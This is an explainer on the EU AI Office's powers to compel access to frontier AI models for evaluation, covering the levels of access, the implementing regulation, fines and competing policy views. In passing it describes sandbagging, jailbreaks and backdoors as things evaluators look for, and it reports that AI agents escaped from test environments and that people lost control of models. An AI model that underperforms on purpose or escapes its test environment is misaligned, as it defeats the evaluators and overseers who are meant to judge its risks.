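# Regulators' access to frontier AI models: the EU AI Office's powers, its capacity to evaluate, and foreign limits on access

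## What it means for a regulator to have access to an AI model

A regulator has access to an AI model when its staff can test the model or inspect its inner workings themselves, rather than relying only on what the developer reports. In the European Union, the regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the 2024 AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to order a company to give it access to a model for evaluation. Britain and the United States also have public bodies that test advanced models, but these bodies need the companies' consent.

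Regulators need access because the company that trained a model knows much more about it than they do. The company knows what data went into the model, what it could do before safety training, and how hard staff tried to make it misbehave. A regulator that must judge the model's risks starts with none of this information. It can ask for documents, and often they will be enough. But the company chose which tests to run and which results to write up, and the regulator can't re-run those tests without access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how limited written evidence can be. OpenAI assured METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful to know but does not show what those results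 were.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A provider is the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model.

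Some general-purpose AI models carry what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. Systemic risks are specific to the most capable models. They could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread widely through products built on the models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

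To decide which models belong in this group, the Act starts with the amount of computing used in training. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip that performs a thousand trillion of these every second would take more than 300 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. The count includes the initial training, later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

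Computing power is only a proxy for capability, since a developer with a more efficient method could build an equally capable model while staying below the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, calls training computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that the threshold will need adjusting. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on grounds such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use. A provider above the threshold may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it,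 according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished.

In practice, an evaluation is an organised attempt to find out what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work, though Article 3 of the Act does not define the term. The AI Office may evaluate a model either to check whether a provider complies with the Act, when documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk.

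### The ladder of access

How much an evaluator can learn about an AI model depends on what the evaluator can see and do. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a new model could help a criminal with modest skills break into a hospital's computer network.

If she has only documents, she can read the provider's account of its own hacking tests and ask whether the test networks resembled a hospital's, how many attempts the model had, and whether the testers gave it the tools a real attacker would use. At the most generous level that Charnock and colleagues describe, the provider hands over full internal reports, transcripts of its staff's attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. These may help her find an error in the provider's reasoning, but she still cannot learn what would have happened in a test the provider never ran.

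Black-box access lets her send the model inputs and read its outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. She can now build a practice copy of a hospital network, connect the model to it and tell it to break in. If it succeeds, she has direct evidence of danger. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, its safety training may have made it refuse, a separate filter may have blocked the answer, or she may have asked in the wrong way. If the provider shares the model's written reasoning, it can help her tell a refusal from a lack of ability. But no one can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so her result depends heavily on her skill in prompting. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's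 safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

Testing a version without safeguards removes much of this doubt. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and they can switch off the filters around it. The evaluator repeats the hospital test on this version. If it completes a break-in that the public version refused to attempt, the public depends on the safeguards for protection, and the next step is to test how easily an attacker could get round them. If it fails too, the evaluator has better evidence that the model lacks the skill. Charnock and colleagues count access to this version as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only text, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes it as "outside-the-box" access, together with access to source code, training data and internal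 records.

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It gives the evaluator a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks each next word or word fragment. Suppose the model produces a working command against the hospital's server once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who runs 500 attempts has about a 61% chance of never seeing one, while a criminal who automates the attempts will soon find one. With grey-box access, an evaluator who already knows a working command can calculate how likely the model was to write it. She may also be able to fine-tune the model by training it a little further on her own hacking exercises, which can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting does not.

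White-box access, the highest level, also lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, and watch its internal computations as it runs. This matters most when even the version without safeguards fails the hospital test and she suspects that the model is sandbagging, or performing below its real ability. She can look for internal patterns that researchers associate with deception, or alter the computations directly and see whether the missing skill appears. Research on models whose weights anyone can download supports the value of these methods, but when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed commercial model.

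Each further level of access also creates risks for the provider. Malicious users could do harm with a helpful-only model, and a skilled outsider can use output probabilities to work out parts of a model's design. White-box access could also let someone reconstruct or steal the weights. Providers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface, or by inviting them on site. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can already provide grey-box access.

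Deep access is of little use if evaluators don't have time to use it. The UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators given three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

EU law covers every level of access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules for evaluations, lists APIs, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model among what the Commission may request access to. Access may extend to everything available to the provider's own employees, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

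### The public evaluators

Six public bodies matter most here, and only the AI Office has the power to compel a company to open its model for evaluation.

The AI Office has no separate legal personality, and references to it in the Act are references to the European Commission. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. The Commission describes informal technical talks with providers, known as compliance dialogues, as its "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases that the talks do not settle.

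The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the AI Office to consult the Board before it evaluates a model. The Board cannot veto an evaluation or order a provider to give access.

**The Scientific Panel** has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, whom the Commission appoints for renewable 24-month terms. The panel itself is advisory, but it can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the Commission may appoint its members to carry out an evaluation. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

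**ENISA**, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises EU institutions and national governments on digital security. Its expertise would help in a test like the hospital example, but Article 92 gives it no power to demand access to a model.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since 2023, often before their release, and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in them. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel access and relies on the companies' goodwill. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026)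 listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy.

**The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** is a small division of the Commerce Department. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* states. Such agreements can evidently give a government considerable access. By May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert. By November,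 however, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

A parallel scheme in the United States is voluntary too. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. If the assessment singles out a model, a participating developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

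### From the Act to enforcement

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules took effect in stages. The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025. The Commission published the Code of Practice shortly before that date, and providers can voluntarily use it to show that they meet those duties. Signatories agree to document their models, respect copyright and, where a model carries systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. They should also give external evaluators suitable access to models with systemic risk, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

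Most of the relevant providers signed the Code. However, providers arrange the access themselves, and the Code defines "appropriate" access only loosely, so signatories have wide discretion over the level of access they give evaluators. For the first year, the AI Office could discuss these choices with providers but could not overrule them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

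## What the AI Office can demand, step by step

The AI Act sets out the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models in a few short articles. Article 90 covers warnings from the Scientific Panel, Article 91 information requests, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 measures against a model, and Article 101 fines. The demands grow heavier from one article to the next, though the AI Office does not always have to take them in order. None of these articles lets officials search a company's offices or copy its servers. The AI Office has to request what it needs from the provider, which risks a fine if it refuses.

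The implementing regulation sets out the details. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final text on 20 July. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) is the response of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It supported the broad access powers and made seven recommendations for strengthening the rest of the draft. In the final text, the Commission took up only part of one recommendation, on the independence of experts.

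### Dialogue and information requests

The AI Act has no separate article on compliance dialogues, the informal talks with which most cases should begin. The AI Office planned to "intensify" these talks once its formal powers began, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission cannot fine a provider for declining to answer a question in them, because Article 101 allows fines for not answering only when the request is formal.

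The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access or a change to a model. Before an access request, this dialogue covers the provider's internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risk. Both structured and compliance dialogues are optional, but an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period within which the Commission can impose a fine, an effect that a compliance dialogue may lack.

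An information request under Article 91 is the first formal step. The Commission can demand the documentation the Act already requires a provider to keep, and any additional information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

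The Commission can make these requests only to check compliance, so in theory it cannot make them out of general curiosity about a model. For models with systemic risk, this limit hardly matters, because almost any question about a model's dangers is relevant to whether the provider has met its duty to reduce the risk.

A case can also begin with a complaint from a downstream provider, a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. Uuk warned that such companies often depend on the provider they complain about, which could retaliate by charging them more or cutting off their service. The institute therefore wanted the Commission to keep complainants' names confidential by default. The final regulation has no such rule, but a complainant can ask the Commission to treat its name as confidential. The Commission may still disclose the name if it finds an overriding reason to.

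### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel can push the AI Office towards a case by issuing a qualified alert. Under Article 90, it may issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the second ground lets the panel flag a dangerous model below the computing threshold, and the Commission can then designate it as posing systemic risk.

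Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. A simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members, must agree to issue it, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel sends it through a secure interface, where it can later correct, withdraw or close the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

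The Commission must then inform the AI Board before it uses its powers to investigate the matter. Article 90 does not oblige it to use those powers, even if all 60 experts agree that a model is dangerous.

If the panel suspects a problem but lacks the evidence for an alert, the member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to request information from the provider. This requires the support of a third of the panel (20 members), which is fewer votes than an alert requires. The AI Office considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. If it agrees, only the members working on that task see the provider's answers.

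### When the AI Office may evaluate a model

Article 92 gives the AI Office two grounds for an evaluation. The first is to check compliance. The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model for this purpose, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It therefore has to request information first, and a provider that answered every question in detail could argue that the information was sufficient.

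The other ground, investigating systemic risks at EU level, covers only models with systemic risk. The AI Office does not have to show that the provider's documents fell short. It also does not have to wait for the Scientific Panel, since Article 92 mentions a qualified alert only as one likely reason for an investigation. For the most capable models, this is probably the quicker route, and it leaves the provider less to dispute.

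On either ground, consulting the AI Board comes first, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's answer. The Commission can then request access, and its request must state:

- the legal basis
- the purpose and the reasons
- the period within which the provider must give access
- the fines for failing to give it.

### What an access decision can require

The Act's brief description of access mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider could have argued that this wording did not cover model weights. The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July removes that doubt by naming the weights. It also lets the Commission ask to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. In the hospital example, evaluators might pause the model halfway through an attempted break-in, read its internal values, change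 some of them and let it continue.

The draft already referred to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The business association AI & Partners called this "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). One company might let hundreds of engineers handle the weights while another allows five. The association wanted the Commission to ask only for access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

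The final text requires access to be "appropriate" to those objectives, which is similar to the association's wording but looser. It also broadens the reference to employees. Access may include the levels of access that employees have, "but is not limited to" them. A provider therefore cannot refuse the Commission access to part of a model solely because its own staff cannot access that part.

AI & Partners also objected that a provider had no way to contest the terms of access before it had to comply. The final regulation creates no procedure for doing so. A provider can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline, and it can challenge an access decision in the EU courts. But under general EU law, a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so the provider would also have to persuade the court to suspend it.

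Each access decision must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each answer) and throughput (how many requests the system can handle). Without these minimums, a provider could formally comply while making serious testing impossible. If its interface accepted only one request a minute, an evaluator who wanted 10,000 attempts at the hospital's server would need about a week. The regulation also forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation", which should cover obstacles the decision doesn't list.

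The Commission probably added the minimum requirements and the ban on constraints after the consultation, since neither appears in PPC Land's detailed account of the draft or in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. According to Digital Watch, the draft called for access "in a timely and effective manner". The final text is firmer, requiring access "without undue delay" and within the decision's time limit.

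The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that could track what the evaluators do. Uuk welcomed this power because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. For example, it could train the model to refuse the exact requests the evaluators had tried, but not similar ones. Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping these logs, which help them notice when someone is stealing weights. The regulation lets the Commission order logging switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The draft would have let it order providers to "disable and remove" logging, but the final text mentions only disabling it.

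One of Uuk's two further recommendations about access was to state expressly that the Commission can test a model both with and without its safeguards. The final regulation doesn't mention versions without safeguards, but its general terms probably cover them. If a provider's staff use a helpful-only version, the Commission can ask for the same access, and withholding that version could count as a constraint that impedes the evaluation. A provider might reply that the helpful-only version is a separate model that it never placed on the market, an argument that an express provision would have ruled out.

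The other recommendation was that evaluations should last long enough for the model's complexity and risk, with the option of an extension. The final text sets no minimum length. The time limit in an access decision is the date by which access must begin, and under the regulation the Commission decides when access ends. This is better for evaluators than the voluntary arrangements, under which the company decides how many days they get, but the Commission could still allow itself too little time.

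### Who carries out the evaluation

The AI Office can evaluate a model with its own staff or have independent experts do it. The Commission can find experts through an open call, and may use the call to build a list to choose from later without a new selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules.

Experts must be independent of every AI provider. To judge this, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, any earlier appointments as an evaluator, and any contracts with a provider during at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Experts must also protect confidential information, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

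Uuk found the draft of these rules weaker than the rules at other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency does not accept experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Experts at the European Food Safety Authority must declare their interests over the previous five years. The draft covered only the previous 12 months, and it focused on contracts, so it missed other ties such as research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards.

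Uuk's proposed remedy would have been lenient at first, because few people know how to evaluate frontier models and many of them work for the companies. Until 2 August 2028, people could have moved straight from a provider to evaluating models, as long as they had no current ties. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would have ruled an expert out. In both periods, experts would have had to wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job with a provider.

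The final text contains none of these periods, though it changes the draft's 12 months to "at least" 12. An expert can evaluate a company's model and join that company soon afterwards. The Commission did accept one of Uuk's points by requiring experts to declare their interests, which the draft did not. They must follow the rule that already binds members of the Scientific Panel, which covers anything that others could reasonably see as compromising, including the circumstances of close family members. The Commission must publish the panel members' declarations, but the new regulation does not extend that duty to other experts.

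A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria, if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Uuk wanted to require the Commission to end the appointment of a compromised expert.

If the Commission reads the rule on contracts strictly, it could exclude some of the most capable evaluators, because organisations such as METR and Apollo gained their experience by testing models under arrangements with the companies. If it reads the rule loosely, providers and critics may question the results. The regulation leaves the experts' technical qualifications to be set in each call, although Uuk wanted it to require a record of evaluating general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Call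 for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on independence and qualifications, but the workshop dealt with evaluators under the Code of Practice.

### Measures, commitments and interim orders

Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 lets it request three kinds of measure. It can tell a provider to comply with the basic duties, such as documentation and copyright. It can require the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. And it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

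Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, but withdrawing a model need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore withdraw a model that it never managed to test. However, it would have difficulty defending the withdrawal of a widely used model in court if its only evidence came from documents.

After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously spoken of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

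During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering to take measures of its own, such as stronger filters against hacking requests. The Commission can make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is quicker than a contested order and gives the provider some influence over the remedy. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, if the measures don't work, or if the model's risks change significantly.

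Because urgent cases may not leave time for these steps, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. If a model were dangerous even though its provider had met every duty, there would be no breach to find, and the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

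Uuk supported interim measures but criticised the draft for not expressly covering models already on the market, and for allowing interim measures only before the Commission opens proceedings for a fine. Uuk called the second limit arbitrary, since investigations can take a long time and a serious risk may come to light halfway through. The final text changed neither point. A provider could also challenge the Commission's authority to create interim measures in the first place. Articles 90 to 93 do not mention them, and the Act authorised the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. The provider could argue that a power to stop sales is more than a detailed arrangement.

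### Fines and the provider's defence

Article 101 caps all fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Providers can be fined for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer an information request properly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, or failing to give access for an evaluation. Refusing access therefore carries the same maximum fine as breaking a safety duty.

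In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. When it sets the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made, including under the Code of Practice.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The final regulation gives providers at least 21 days to do so, up from at least 14 in the draft. The response may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of supporting evidence. Three weeks is still short for a dispute about the inner workings of a frontier model, though the Commission can set a longer period or grant an extension.

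The provider can also see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, but only after it receives those findings, and with confidential passages blacked out. The Commission shows the full file to a small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider, who may not share what they read with their client. An adviser who takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission. These rules protect other companies' secrets, which may appear in documents from a downstream provider that complained or from a rival developer.

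In its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, called the safeguards for business secrets "disproportionately weak". It objected to the Commission's discretion to decide what to black out and asked for a longer period in which companies could oppose disclosure. Under the final text, a company has one week to object. If the Commission rejects the objection, it must give reasons and wait at least another week before it discloses the information.

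The public has no right to see any of this. Uuk asked the Commission to publish a summary of every evaluation, with trade secrets removed, and to let civil society groups and independent researchers submit evidence during proceedings. The final regulation provides for neither. The Commission may still publish summaries, but it does not have to share its findings with anyone outside.

Uuk also noticed that Article 101 and the draft both mentioned periodic penalties, which grow for each day or week that a company fails to comply, but did not set out when the Commission could impose them or how high they could go. The EU's rules for large online platforms specify both. The final regulation still mentions periodic penalties without these details, so the Commission would face legal uncertainty if it tried to use them. This matters most for access, because a regulator that has been denied access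 to a model wants it soon, and a single fine many months later does little to make the provider grant it quickly.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. The period starts on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, on the day it stops. It starts again whenever the Commission takes a step in its investigation, such as requesting information or access, inviting the provider to a structured dialogue or opening proceedings. These restarts can extend the deadline to ten years at most, not counting time when the case is before the EU's Court of Justice. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. Uuk considered these periods appropriate and in line with EU competition law.

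### The systems added in 2026

The AI Office also gained a wider role in July 2026, when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the Office's new enforcement powers among the regulation's main changes. These powers concern AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models.

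The AI Act already gave the AI Office a part in supervising AI systems built on a model from the same provider, such as a company's chatbot running on its own language model. In its November 2025 Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought sole responsibility for most of these systems, and for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, such as an assistant inside a social network.

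A further set of draft rules suggests that the final law still covers platforms. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported in October that the draft procedures would apply to platform operators as well as model providers. Six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period for imposing fines, again with a limit of ten years, and companies would see the full file only through outside advisers. The Omnibus did not change the articles on model evaluations, so the AI Office has the same power to inspect a model as before, but it is now responsible for more products.

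### A worked example

Suppose a provider with annual turnover of €20 billion released a model with systemic risk in the EU in November 2026, and the AI Office doubts its claim that the model cannot help criminals break into hospital networks. The dates below are invented, but the steps follow the Act and the implementing regulation.

| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Compliance dialogue | The AI Office writes to ask how the provider tested the model's hacking skills. The answers are vague. |
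| 1 February | Information request | The Commission gives the provider until 22 February to send its full test reports. The reports cover only the version with safeguards. |
| 8 March | Consultation | The AI Office consults the AI Board about an evaluation to investigate systemic risk. |
| 5 April | Access decision | The Commission demands the version without safeguards and on-site access to the weights by 26 April. |
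| 26 April | Deadline | The provider opens an API to the public version and refuses the rest. |
| 1 June | Proceedings | The Commission opens proceedings for failure to give access. |
| 6 September | Preliminary findings | The provider has until 27 September to respond, and its outside advisers can see the file. |
| 13 December | Decision | The Commission imposes a fine. |

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's €20 billion annual turnover, or €600 million. The Commission would probably set a lower figure if the provider had given partial access in good faith, and a higher one if it had ignored the decision. The provider could then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

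Eleven months after the first letter, the AI Office still would not have tested the version it asked for. The law allows a faster process. The only minimum period in the table is the 21 days for responding to the preliminary findings. The Commission could also have sent the access decision in January, because an investigation of systemic risk needs no prior information request. But no step in the table guarantees the AI Office access to the model. If the provider still refused after paying the fine, the Commission could issue a new access decision and begin again, or restrict the model under Article 93 without having tested it.

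The order of the steps also matters. Until 1 June, the Commission could have ordered interim measures if it had evidence of an urgent risk to hospitals. Under the wording that Uuk criticised, it lost that option when it opened proceedings. If new evidence of danger emerged in July, it would have to use Article 93 instead, where the provider can normally expect to be heard first.

The provider would gain little by waiting for the case to expire, because the five-year period does not begin while it withholds access. If it granted access on 15 November 2027, the Commission would have until 15 November 2032 to fine it. Each new investigative step could extend that deadline, up to 15 November 2037.

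## Four views on how governments should examine frontier models

The AI Act lets the AI Office do anything from asking an informal question to demanding a model's weights, but it doesn't settle how far the Office should usually go. Governments, companies and researchers also disagree about who should examine frontier models. Some would rely on dialogue and company documents, and use compulsion only when necessary. Others would put government evaluators inside the companies. A third group would have independent auditors do the work under public rules. The US administration has acted on a fourth view, that the developer's home government should decide who sees the most dangerous capabilities. Several proposals combine two of these views.

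### Dialogue first, with compulsion in reserve

This is the AI Office's stated practice. Before its formal powers began, the European Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because its compliance dialogues with providers would continue.

One argument for this approach is that providers know their own models better than outsiders do. A provider's engineers can explain in an afternoon why a hacking test gave an odd result, whereas an outside team might need weeks. Engineers will also probably say more in an informal talk than in a formal reply that lawyers have checked for anything that could lead to a fine. Talks can also be quick. If the AI Office points out that a provider tested only the version with safeguards, the provider can run the missing test without waiting for a formal decision. Finally, a small office can read documents from every major provider,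 but it could thoroughly test only a few models.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also favoured cooperation. In September 2026, she told EU lawmakers that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how to "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Pacing means limiting how fast the most advanced models improve.

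Companies have their own reasons to prefer documents. Every extra person or connection with access to a model's weights gives a thief another way to steal them. Companies also worry about trade secrets, because an expert who examines several rivals' models learns how each works. CCIA Europe made protecting such secrets a main point of its response to the draft implementing regulation. Evaluations also take up engineers and computing power, often when the company is preparing a release, and the work multiplies if the EU, Britain and the United States each want their own tests.

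The Commission has already gone beyond informal talks by sending companies information requests, though these still rely on the companies to supply the evidence. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed in October that it had sent requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information, including how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

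Virkkunen concedes much to critics of this approach. She said that some models have become so powerful that evaluating them is increasingly difficult, and that proper testing takes highly skilled specialists, experience and time. She also warned that competition could push companies to release products without enough testing. The difficulty of testing is a reason to let the companies do it, since they have the specialists, but a regulator should be wary of relying on their reports if competition leads them to cut their tests short.

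Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pressed this second point in an open letter to EU leaders, with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises it, the signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company used. A provider that understated this figure could appear to fall below the threshold for systemic risk. The signatories also want the Commission to follow its information requests with its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

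The signatories and the AI Office disagree about how soon the Office should use its stronger powers. The signatories are not asking for a different law, and the Office has never ruled out using those powers. Dialogue works best when a provider believes that a vague answer will lead to a test. If the Office could not run a competent test, the provider would lose little by being vague, so even dialogue, the gentlest of the four approaches, depends on some ability to test models.

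### Government evaluators inside the companies

Hungary has proposed going much further than the AI Act. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper calling for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that these experts could take part while a company was still developing and testing a model. They could assess the risks themselves and, if necessary, slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous.

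The main argument for this is timing. An evaluator who arrives with an access decision sees a model at one moment, perhaps months after the company learned what it could do. An expert working alongside the developers could notice each new version getting better at breaking into the practice hospital network and ask for a pause before the model succeeded. The team could also watch the tests. That has become more important since AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, because a company can now cause harm with a model it is only testing.

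Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, defended the plan on 1 December, before a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers. He said that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just made similar proposals in an essay, including a role for independent experts in development and testing. Tanács thought this showed that governments should take up such ideas, because developers' voluntary commitments are not enough. He also argued that the EU as a whole could act much more effectively than its member states separately.

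The leading American laboratories are outside the EU, however, so European experts could work inside one only if the company agreed or the EU made their presence a condition of selling the model in Europe. The US government could object in either case. The power to stop development would be even harder to use, because a company could give up the European market and continue the work in the US.

An American regulator would not face that obstacle with American companies. In November 2026, US Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal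 deployment to a company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

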